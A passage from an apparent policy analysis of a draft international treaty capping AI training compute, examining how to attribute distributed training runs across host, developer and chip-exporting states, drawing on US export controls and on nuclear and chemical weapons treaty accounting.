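Broader evidence also suggests that trade rules can help agreements attract members. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 and finds that those with more trade restrictions tended to attract more new members after they entered into force. This is a correlation, and governments may be more willing to include trade restrictions in treaties they expect others to join. The paper also cites a 2003 study that disputes whether trade rules made the Montreal Protocol more attractive. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg,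 Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds that trade liberalization was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments, which suggests that better market access can help as well.

A compute treaty should therefore do more than impose restrictions. It would probably need to offer non-parties something, such as access to chips or money for inspections.

### The same formula for compute

For a compute quota, "production" would be the FLOP performed in a state and "imports" the FLOP that its developers use abroad. "Exports" would be the FLOP that its data centers perform for foreign developers. With the 1993 rule, the formula becomes:

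compute used = FLOP performed at home + FLOP used abroad − FLOP performed for other parties' developers

The table applies this to the example run, then to a separate job in which a developer from N rents 3×10^23 FLOP in B. Figures are in units of 10^23 FLOP.

| Account | Performed at home | Used abroad | Subtracted | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example run | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| B, example run | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
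| B, job for a developer from N | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For the example run, the result is the same as counting everything against the developer's home state. The work in N enters A's account as an import. The 1993 rule matters only in the last row, where it leaves the operations in B's account because no other party will count them. B would then have a reason to charge N's developer more, or to urge N's government to join.

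The parties could instead apply the rule to chips. C exported the chips in N, which would amount to just under 200 H100s if the work there took a month. If C had a quota for computing capacity, those chips would still count against it after export. But they would count even if N used them for weather forecasts. A treaty that also counted the work in N against A would have to keep the two accounts separate to avoid counting the same computing twice.

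### What the draft agreement says about non-parties

Article I of the draft allows only parties to "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Since N has not consented, the article can't bind N. In practice, it commits the parties to denying N such chips.

Article V, on declared facilities, doesn't mention clusters in non-parties. If its "jurisdiction" means territory, A's company could own a cluster in N without A breaking this article.

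Article VI covers the supply of new chips. Sales and transfers of AI chips to non-parties have a "presumption of denial", meaning that the Coalition Technical Body would normally refuse them. The same applies to the machines that make AI chips. Parties may sell other advanced chips to non-parties only with the body's authorization.

Denying N new chips would not remove those it already has. The MIRI team expects chips in non-parties to wear out and become obsolete, and considers it virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art replacements if the United States, China and their close allies all belong to the coalition. Relying on this is plausible for large runs, which need many chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 80,000 H100s for a year at 40 percent of their rated speed, and the chips would cost about $2.5 billion at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price. N's share of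 the example run needs only about $6 million worth of chips, which would be much easier to smuggle or to keep from before the treaty, so export controls would support a high limit better than a low one.

Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in party states, though Scher and colleagues mention a ban on remote access as a possible further step. The permission appears only in their notes to Article VI. If renting a chip remotely counts as "operating" it, Article I already forbids what those notes allow. This reading is plausible because the notes to Article VIII describe an employee who "remotely operates chips" in another country. The treaty should define "operating".

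The permission may also weaken the incentive to join. The MIRI team suggests offering members access to the coalition's chips, but a non-party that can rent the same chips already has much of that benefit. The parties could offer members lower prices or priority when chips are scarce.

Beyond trade restrictions, Article XII lets parties take "Protective Actions" against anyone, including a non-party, on credible evidence of work toward superintelligence. These can escalate from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, though normally only after measures such as sanctions. Parties promise not to treat a justified action as aggression, but N has not promised this, so it would keep its rights under general international law.

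### A developer from N that rents chips in B

Suppose a company from N trains a model with 8×10^23 FLOP at home and 3×10^23 in B. The total is again 1.1×10^24 FLOP, but a treaty that bound only the parties' own developers would not cover any of the run.

B would be the only state with both a duty and the power to act. It could ask the company for the run's total, but could not check the answer with N's government if N refused to cooperate. The draft's inspectors might notice the link to a site in N, but would not see how much computing took place there.

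The draft would let the Coalition Technical Body restrict a data center's network connections to prevent illegal training. This might not stop a training method that communicates rarely. Each compressed update in the Covenant-72B run was about 2 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry in under three minutes.

A safer rule would let non-party customers run existing models in party states, but let them train models there only if the entire run took place in declared facilities. B would then refuse the 3×10^23 FLOP job because of its connection to N, whatever total the company declared. The parties could also allow each non-party developer up to 10^22 FLOP of training without this condition. That is 1 percent of the limit, so chips in party states could add little to a run elsewhere, provided that the parties added up the compute used by all of the developer's accounts in those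 states.

N could earn wider access by accepting inspections, as non-parties could under the Montreal Protocol's exemption. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can give an outside state a right, but the state must then comply with the conditions attached to it. A right to rent chips for larger runs could depend on N declaring all the compute its developers used for them. The draft's notes create no such right, so the treaty itself would have to create it.

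### Foreign reach, relocation and missing evidence

N might object that A has no right to regulate work in a data center on N's territory. General international law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have accepted a duty to apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad. But N could forbid the data center to hand over its records, leaving A's company unable to obey both governments. A could avoid part of this conflict by requiring the company to obtain a right to the records before sending any work to N, and to stay out of N if local law made that impossible.

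The developer might respond by moving its headquarters to N. A and B could still stop the work on their own territory, so the company would have to find enough chips elsewhere. To complete the example run in a month entirely in N, it would need about 1,070 H100s, worth some $33 million. Cost may not prevent such a move under a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty could still count the company as A's for a few years after the move, or for as long as people in A controlled it, but A would have little power over a company with no staff or property left there.

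Shipping companies similarly avoid fishing rules by registering vessels in states outside a treaty. The convention on Atlantic tuna restricts imports of fish caught by such vessels. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* credits these restrictions with bringing Belize, Honduras, Panama and others into the convention. The MIRI team proposes a comparable ban on importing AI services developed in states that have not joined the agreement.

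Banning imports of all of N's AI services is easier than banning only those based on illegal runs. The Montreal Protocol's parties considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea in 1993 because detection would have cost far more than it was worth. A finished model likewise carries no reliable record of how many FLOP its developer used or where. Parties could instead require anyone selling a foreign model to document its training, although the seller could forge the documents.

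The hardest problem is the lack of evidence from N. The draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-parties but doesn't oblige them to. The coalition's Executive Council may ask N for information, but N may ignore the request and has no duty to admit inspectors. Satellites are unlikely to find a site with 200 chips.

Most of the usable evidence would therefore have to come from the parties' own territory. In the example, A can demand the company's contracts, payment records and training logs, and B's operator may have noticed traffic to N. The draft also offers asylum to people who report violations, which could encourage staff in N to do so.

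The treaty could put the burden of proof on the developer when it controls the missing records. Suppose A learns that its company used 200 H100s in N for 30 days, but the company refuses to show what they did. At full rated speed, the chips could have performed 5.1×10^23 FLOP. A could add this maximum to the 9×10^23 FLOP from A and B and treat the run as 1.4×10^24 FLOP until the company proved a lower figure. The presumption would overstate the actual total by about 3×10^23 FLOP, but the company could correct it by producing its logs. The presumption would not help if A never learned about the site in N, or if the developer belonged to N and had nothing to lose in a party state.

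## Export conditions on AI chips as a link to the exporting state

A's company may not be the only source of information about the work done in N. C is also connected to the site, because it licensed the export of the chips. An export license can carry conditions that last as long as the chips do, so other parties might argue that C is responsible for how the chips are used. But even if C can obtain information about the run and can stop it, that doesn't necessarily mean the run should count against C.

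### How export law follows a chip

The United States has detailed export rules for AI chips, so they are a good guide to what C could do. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to license a shipment and on what conditions. BIS keeps its authority after delivery, so the buyer may need another license to send the chips to a third country (a re-export) or to pass them to someone else in the same country (an in-country transfer).

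American law covers some chips that have never been in the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, BIS claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

Other conditions concern who uses the chips and for what. Many of these depend on what the exporter knows, which US law defines broadly to include having reason to know something and being aware that it is highly probable. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay $140 million for violations it had reason to know about, in what Morgan Lewis describes as the first settlement of its kind. Another rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone who knows of a violation from using, storing, financing or servicing the item involved.

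Site visits depend more on the host state. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and that its agents carried out an on-site check of Megaspeed with Singapore law enforcement the next month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, whereas N's share of the example run takes a month.

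### American measures since 2024

Summaries of the American rules often disagree, partly because BIS announced the end of its broadest measure eighteen months before formally removing it.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user program for data centers | October 2024 | reportedly removed |
| AI diffusion rule | January 2025 | never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
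| Guidance on training for restricted customers | May 2025 | interprets older rules |
| Authorizations for two Gulf companies | November 2025 | individual approvals with conditions |
| Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | January 2026 | final rule |
| Rule on remote access | November 2026 | in force; comments due by January 19, 2027 |
| Bill extending export controls to remote access | introduced in 2025 | passed the House only |

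The validated end-user program let a data center prove its security once and then receive chips under a general authorization. *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that this replaced many individual licenses. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers. The host government also had to give assurances that the technology would be safe and secure.

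BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, turned this into a worldwide system. BIS measured computing capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). Most countries were each to receive 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

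The diffusion rule is especially relevant because it set out how to count exported chips against allocations. BIS explained in its answers to exporters' questions that chips shipped under an ordinary license would count against the host country's allocation. If the buyer became a "national" validated end user, its chips would instead count against the buyer's own allocation in that country. Chips for "universal" validated end users, which could build in many countries under one approval, would not count against the host country's allocation either.

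If C had used the same system, the chips in N would have counted against N or the company that received them, not against C. The rule is weak evidence of what would be fair, since the exporting state wrote it, but it does show that an exporter can plan to count chips by destination.

The version of the regulations on CustomsMobile in August 2026 still required companies with universal status to notify BIS 60 days before transferring chips between countries. Those headquartered in the United States or a close ally could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies.

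Most of the diffusion rule's duties were due to begin on May 15, 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that BIS removed the validated end-user framework for data centers at the same time. That removal is less certain, because the official summary mentions only the diffusion rule and the validated end-user program is older than that rule.

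In May 2025 BIS also warned that training AI models for customers from arms-embargoed countries, including China, could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Anyone who supplies chips with knowledge of such a use needs a license. BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The site in N, with just under 200 H100s, would need only about 0.3 megawatts.

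A year later, BIS clarified who counts as a Chinese customer. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that the license requirement applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, wherever those subsidiaries operate. This hardware rule therefore uses the developer's nationality, determined by its parent company, as a link to a state.

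The Gulf approvals show how much can depend on individual licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Morgan Lewis quotes the administration as promising "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but this doesn't establish whether the companies must report individual training runs.

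The conditions for China are more specific. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of certain chips. The rule requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. It also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.

### Renting chips that a customer could not import

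For years, American export controls did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported.

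BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of this gap by regulating the supply of chips to the data center. Anyone shipping or transferring advanced chips now needs a license if they know the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

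Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The control also covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

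BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. This resembles the draft treaty's test for chips that are networked to work together. If the developer in the example came from a restricted country and every site worked for 30 days at 40 percent of its rated speed, the capacity would be:

| Sites counted | H100s | Million TPP |
|---|---|---|
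| N | 195 | 3.1 |
| B and N | 487 | 7.7 |
| A, B and N | 1,072 | 17.0 |

The total passes 12 million TPP only if regulators count all three sites as linked. They might not, because sites that merge their copies of a model every 38 minutes do not clearly operate as a unified whole.

A customer could also stay below the threshold and run the chips for longer. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 700 H100s could perform almost 9×10^24 FLOP in a year, nearly nine times the lowest proposed limit for a single run.

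The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to Gayed, monthly reporting starts on December 1, 2026.

### What C could find out

Under rules like these, C would learn who bought the chips in N and where they were supposed to go, and might also learn who owned the operator's customers. This information would not show whether the chips were used in a run with other sites in A and B, or how many FLOP they performed.

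Even the basic reports could omit small orders. According to JD Supra, one exemption in the diffusion rule required notice to BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more. That threshold equals about 202 H100s, slightly more than the site in N needs.

C could ask for better information when it granted the license. It could require the operator to report any customer that used more than 7,000 H100-hours for training, roughly the amount needed for 10^22 FLOP. The job in N would use about 140,000 H100-hours. The report would name the customer and give the run's reference number and planned total compute.

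C could then warn A, but only if C's law allowed it to share information from licenses. The license should therefore include the operator's consent for C to pass the report to the treaty body. Otherwise C might have the missing figure but be unable to share it.

The operator could still lie in its report. C could compare the report with the number of chips it had licensed and ask N to admit inspectors, but a visit after the job would reveal little unless the operator had kept its records. C can therefore obtain information only if it set the right conditions before the sale and if N or the operator cooperates afterward.

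### Whether C could stop the work

C has more influence over the operator's next order than over the chips already in N. It could revoke the license, refuse new ones and forbid its own companies to repair the machines. An operator that buys thousands of chips a year might cancel the run to protect its supply, but one that had bought 200 chips and needed no more could ignore C until the run was over.

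The American deadline gives existing data centers 90 days to comply, three times as long as N's share of the run takes. The stated penalty is a restriction on future exports.

C can't switch off the chips from abroad unless the chips have a mechanism for it, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switches. If future chips had one, and N had agreed to its use, C could stop the work in N almost immediately. The run's total compute would then stay at 9×10^23 FLOP unless the developer moved the job elsewhere.

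N would have a serious objection to such a mechanism. Its company paid for the chips, which might also serve hospitals or government ministries. C could use its power over the chips in a trade dispute unrelated to AI training. Even without a kill switch, N could complain that C was enforcing its own law on N's territory without N's consent.

The United States has been willing to pressure host governments. BIS says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and consider import restrictions or stricter licensing for them. Companies can also face conflicting demands from two governments. Morgan Lewis warns that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them.

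A written agreement between C and N would address much of the sovereignty objection. In return for chips, N could accept reports, inspections and a procedure for suspending computing jobs. It would still be bargaining with a supplier it might not be able to replace, but it would know the conditions before its companies built anything.

### How nuclear suppliers keep track of their material

Nuclear trade is the closest precedent for conditions that follow a product abroad. Supplier states such as Australia, Canada and the United States sell uranium under agreements in which the buyer's government promises to use it peacefully. The buyer typically also needs the supplier's consent to reprocess the material or transfer it to another country. Uranium subject to such promises is called "obligated".

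Uranium from different suppliers mixes during processing, and nobody can then separate the atoms by origin, so the accounts track quantities rather than particular atoms. If a plant mixes 30 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium with 70 tonnes of other uranium of the same kind, 30 percent of the product carries Australian obligations. If a reactor uses fuel made from that product, 30 percent of the plutonium it creates also carries them. Operators record each quantity under a code for the supplier.

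Companies can also exchange obligations without moving any uranium, if the authorities concerned allow it. Suppose two plants each hold 100 tonnes of uranium in the same chemical form and enrichment. A customer wants 60 more tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium at plant 2, so the plants exchange the obligations on 60 tonnes.

| | Australian-obligated | Canadian-obligated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
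| Plant 1 before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Plant 1 after | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Plant 2 before | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Plant 2 after | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Australia's obligations still cover 120 tonnes and Canada's 80. Each plant still holds 100 tonnes, which an inspector can weigh.

These labels give suppliers rights over the material but don't make them responsible for everything the buyer does. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and supplier states tightened their export rules, but they did not treat the explosion as a Canadian one.

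### Labels for chips and for FLOP

A chip is easier to label than uranium because it remains a separate object and can have its own serial number. C could record that its obligations cover 195 particular H100s. If the operator returned ten faulty chips and received replacements from another supplier, the two suppliers could move C's obligations to the new chips. An inspector could check the record by reading the chips' serial numbers.

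A FLOP leaves no physical object behind, so an inspector would have to rely on records of the job. Exchanging labels between equal numbers of FLOP would add another entry to those records, and nobody could check it against a physical stock.

The proportional method could be applied only on paper, because a model can't usefully be divided and each copy contains the results of the whole run. Chips from C performed 18 percent of the run, so C might claim rights over 18 percent of the model, much as a uranium supplier claims rights over a share of the plutonium produced from its uranium.

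The diffusion rule would have extended US export controls to some unpublished models trained abroad with at least 10^26 operations on advanced chips covered by US law. BIS removed this control in November 2026.

### Whether the run should count against C

The case for charging C is strongest when no other party is involved. Suppose a developer from N performs all 1.1×10^24 FLOP in N, on chips that C licensed. If none of that compute counts against C, it can profit from selling chips for a run that no party could legally host. Charging C would give it a reason to refuse the sale.

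But C decides how many chips to license, not how many FLOP they will perform for one customer. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the 195 chips in N could perform about 1.2×10^25 FLOP in five years, and N's share of the example run is 1.6 percent of that. C could have approved the sale without knowing that the operator would later rent the chips to A's company. Attributing N's share to C would also count it twice if A's total already included the whole run.

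It may be unclear which state is the exporter. An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a firm in Singapore resells. If the treaty chose the state whose export law covers the chip, it could attribute much of the world's training to the United States because of the US foreign direct product rules, and the United States would be unlikely to accept that. If the treaty chose the last state to ship the chip, sellers could route chips through a state outside the treaty.

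A badly written charge would also reward exporters for attaching fewer conditions. If a treaty charged C because its license required reports and let it stop a job, C could avoid the charge by selling the same chips without conditions. The other parties would lose their best source of information about N, and the run would still take place.

BIS has already changed its conditions for other reasons. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS abandoned the diffusion rule amid protests from industry and allied governments. This shows that the conditions are easy to withdraw when they become a burden, though it isn't evidence that exporting states would drop them to escape a treaty charge.

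A better rule would require every exporting party to impose the same minimum conditions, and would judge C by whether it imposed them. C would be in breach if it sold chips without requiring reports, or if it received a report of the job in N and told nobody. As with a host state, a customer's deception would not put C in breach if C had made reasonable checks. If the parties also wanted a quota for exporters, they could count the chips when C licensed them, since that figure would be known before the sale and C would control it.

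### Belfield's secure chips agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the researcher Haydn Belfield proposes using chip exports to make importing states regulate training themselves. The proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" is modeled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports depend on international safeguards. Its parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that lost access could regain it by complying again.

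Under this agreement, C would have to check N's status before licensing the chips. If N was not compliant and C approved a large sale anyway, C would have broken its own promise, whatever the chips were later used for. If N was compliant, its government would supervise the data center and the agency would monitor N, so C would not need to police the data center by itself.

Belfield suggests starting with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity and records its transfers from factory to destruction. Reports from Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough at first. Later stages would add random audits and security features on the chips. Governments could also share limited information about data centers and large cloud jobs, which would be more useful for the example run than the registry alone.

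The proposal depends on exporters' control over supply. Belfield argues that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one company, while each of the dual-use nuclear goods that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Like the MIRI team, Belfield expects stockpiled chips to become outdated quickly. Exporters would have reason to take part because they wouldn't want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their safety rules and their companies.

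Belfield acknowledges several objections. Restrictions encourage smuggling and give excluded states a reason to build their own chips. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent an agreement that allows only some states to have large clusters. China might see the agreement as another hostile measure, though Belfield replies that it would at least offer a way to regain access, which the export controls of the time did not.

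Distributed training is a more direct problem. Belfield assumes that frontier training needs huge, visible concentrations of chips, and concedes that the proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training advanced significantly. The 200 chips in N might not count as a large quantity. To cover them, exporters would have to add up small sales to the same buyer and its affiliates, and apply the safeguards once the total was large enough to matter under the treaty's limit.

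## What earlier treaties show about declarations that do not match

If A reports what its company trained, B reports the jobs in its data centers and C reports the chips it licensed, their accounts of the example run may disagree. Governments have long dealt with this problem under existing agreements on chemicals, nuclear material and conventional arms, where two states report the same transfer and their figures often differ.

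### How many chemical transfers fail to match

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as triethanolamine, an ingredient of cosmetics and cement. Schedule 2 lies in between. Each year, every party must declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it exported to and imported from each other country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, compares the exporter's figure with the importer's.

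The OPCW records a discrepancy only when the gap between two states' declarations exceeds a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kg and 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals. If one state declares an export of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the other declares an import of 20 tonnes, the OPCW records the 35-tonne gap. It would not record a discrepancy if the importer declared 30 tonnes, because the gap would be only 25 tonnes.

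Even with this allowance, most of the larger transfers do not match. The table's 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), its 2022 figures from the OPCW (2024) and its 2023 figures from the OPCW (2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
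| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The share is a percentage of the transfers above the threshold, because smaller transfers cannot produce a gap large enough to count. The Stimson Center adds that the rates before 2019 were similar. These counts don't show what quantity of chemicals is in doubt, because a gap of 31 tonnes counts the same as one of 3,000 tonnes.

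Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers almost always match. The sending and receiving states both reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023 and nine of the ten in 2022, and only the receiving state reported the remaining one in each year. It helps that there are so few of these transfers. Both states must also normally notify the OPCW of each one at least 30 days in advance, so they are reporting a specific shipment they already know about, whereas for the other schedules each state adds up a whole year's trade by itself.

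### Why the figures differ

Most of the causes the OPCW has identified for mismatched declarations are ordinary. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent. Officials mistype a number, enter liters as kilograms, or confuse kilograms with tonnes. A correctly typed figure can also be misread, because "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others.

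Other gaps appear although both states have followed their own rules. The guidance gives these examples:

| Cause | Exporter declares | Importer declares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different limits for mixtures | 25.8 tonnes, leaving out only mixtures with a low concentration of the chemical | 21 tonnes, leaving out stronger mixtures too | gap of 4.8 tonnes |
| Exporter leaves out companies with small sales | 1.2 tonnes | 2.6 tonnes | gap of 1.4 tonnes |
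| One mixture under several names | 58 tonnes of the mixture | 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes of its two ingredients | three discrepancies |
| Shipment at the end of the year | the whole shipment in year 1 | the whole shipment in year 2 | one discrepancy in each year |

In the third and fourth cases, nothing is missing and nobody has miscounted. Once a state explains these discrepancies, the OPCW can remove them from its records without either state having to correct its declaration.

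Differences in national limits are harder to remove because they are written into law. OPCW decisions let states leave mixtures containing 30 percent or less of most Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals out of their declarations, but some states apply a stricter limit. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), the United Kingdom has no minimum quantity for declaring Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. A careful state can therefore cause a mismatch by reporting more than its partner does.

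Declarations can also fail to match because a chemical is misidentified. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporter records 20 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical under the name of another. The OPCW notices a gap of 35 tonnes in the declarations for the first chemical. When the exporter corrects the mistake, the gap shrinks to 15 tonnes and no longer counts as a discrepancy. But the correction also raises its exports of the second chemical from 11 to 31 tonnes, which it should have declared. The OPCW had not flagged the second chemical, so the allowance that filters out trivial gaps had also hidden a real omission.

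Customs records help only partly, because one customs code can cover several chemicals, so the OPCW keeps a list that gives each chemical a registry number as well as the customs code. The 2024 edition has 2,236 entries, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The published totals aren't broken down by cause. The list of causes suggests that most discrepancies come from clerical errors and differing definitions, but some could come from concealment. With more than 550 discrepancies a year, a state that deliberately left out a shipment would not stand out.

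### What the 2008 guidelines changed

For the first eleven years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its parties had no agreed meaning of "import" and "export". One state might count a shipment when it crossed the border, while another might rely on the invoice. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008) defined both terms by physical movement. The exporter is the state from which the chemical was dispatched, even if another state produced it, and the importer is the state of intended destination. Neither definition includes a country that the shipment only passes through.

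Suppose a trading company in State A sells 40 tonnes of a chemical to a buyer in State B but ships it from a port in State C. Under the guidelines, C has exported 40 tonnes to B, and A has exported nothing. If B copies the seller's address from the invoice and declares an import from A, the OPCW finds two discrepancies. B has declared an import from A that A did not declare as an export, and C has declared an export to B that B did not declare as an import from C. To remove both, B has to correct its declaration to name C as the exporter.

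Governments could easily make the same mistake when declaring a training run. B's operator may bill a subsidiary in a state where no computing took place. Unless the treaty specifies whether to declare the customer's address, the developer's nationality or the location of the chips, even honest governments will fill in the form differently.

The guidelines are voluntary and don't tell states how to collect their data. Fifteen years later the discrepancy rate was 70 percent, so they had not solved the problem. They may have prevented some mismatches, but discrepancy rates that start in 2019 can't show how many. States also continue to misunderstand them. The OPCW's *Guide pour remplir le formulaire de réponse relatif aux disparités* (2024), the French version of its updated guidance, lists a wrongly identified exporter or importer as a separate cause of discrepancies. The 2022 version let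 a state keep its figure if its national limit for mixtures was stricter than the OPCW's, but the 2024 version lists a stricter limit among the causes that require a correction.

### Who has to explain a chemical discrepancy

Each year the OPCW sends both states a letter listing their discrepancies. The OPCW's non-binding *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) recommends eight steps for resolving them. A state first compares the letter with its own declaration and with earlier letters, then checks its addition, its customs records and its companies' figures. If these checks don't explain a discrepancy, it contacts the other state. If the discrepancy remains, it tells the OPCW and considers whether some of its traders don't know they have to report. Finally, it sends the OPCW the result and any correction.

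The handbook only "requests" a reply and sets no deadline or penalty for silence. A state can also reply without resolving the discrepancy, because the OPCW's reply form lets it confirm that it has checked its figure and found no error. If both states choose this option, their figures still don't match and neither has to do anything more.

Mismatches are harder to resolve when a state's laws forbid it to show another government its companies' trade data. The state may then offer only hints, such as the port or the approximate date, or ask its own company to contact the customer abroad. The OPCW gives each discrepancy a unique key, so that officials can discuss it by email without naming the other state or the chemical. But the OPCW creates the key only after a mismatch appears, so the key doesn't identify individual shipments, and officials still have to work out which deliveries make up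 the two totals.

Late declarations cause further gaps. In 2024 only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities did so on time, according to the OPCW. If only one of the two states involved in a transfer has declared it, the whole transfer may appear as a discrepancy.

When a state exports to a non-party, there is no second declaration to compare with its own. In 2023, seven states reported exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to a total of three non-parties. The convention partly makes up for the missing declaration with an end-use certificate. The buyer states the quantity and purpose and promises not to resell the chemical, and the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful. N's government could sign a similar statement about the work of A's company, but no other state's report could confirm it.

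### Weighing nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares reports on nuclear material, and its inspectors can also measure the material itself. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, first published in 1972, each state divides its nuclear facilities into accounting areas. It must report every transfer into or out of an area within 30 days of the end of the month. The report gives the batch, the date, and the sending and receiving areas, so the IAEA can look for the other side's report of the same batch. This accounting covers all the material, regardless of which supplier's conditions apply to it.

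The first check concerns one shipment:

shipper-receiver difference = quantity the shipper states − quantity the receiver measures

The second concerns everything that happened in one area between two stocktakings. The result is called "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500.0 kg of uranium. A foreign supplier reports sending it 200.0 kg, but the plant measures 199.7 kg on arrival, so the shipper-receiver difference is 0.3 kg. The plant ships out 150.0 kg during the year and has 549.0 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 500.0 + 199.7 − 150.0 − 549.0, or 0.7 kg. If the plant had used the supplier's figure instead of its own, the result would have been 1.0 kg, and the 0.3 kg difference over the delivery would have looked like a loss inside the plant.

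Some gap is normal because no scale is perfect. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.3 kg for each stocktaking and 0.1 kg for the receipts and for the shipments. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

σ = √(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.45 kg

A common rule is to investigate any gap larger than three times this figure, or about 1.3 kg here. If the errors follow a bell curve, measurement error alone would produce such a gap about three times in a thousand. The 0.7 kg gap is below this limit, so it needs no special explanation. The same is true of the 0.3 kg difference in the delivery. If the supplier's scale also has an error of 0.1 kg, the combined error is 0.14 kg, and the difference is below the limit of 0.42 kg.

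The chemical threshold is the same for every shipment of a given chemical, however accurately the states measured it. The nuclear test allows larger discrepancies when measurements are less accurate, so it can miss a dangerous theft. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an error of 1 percent, one standard deviation is 80 kg, and the IAEA considers 8 kg enough for a possible bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

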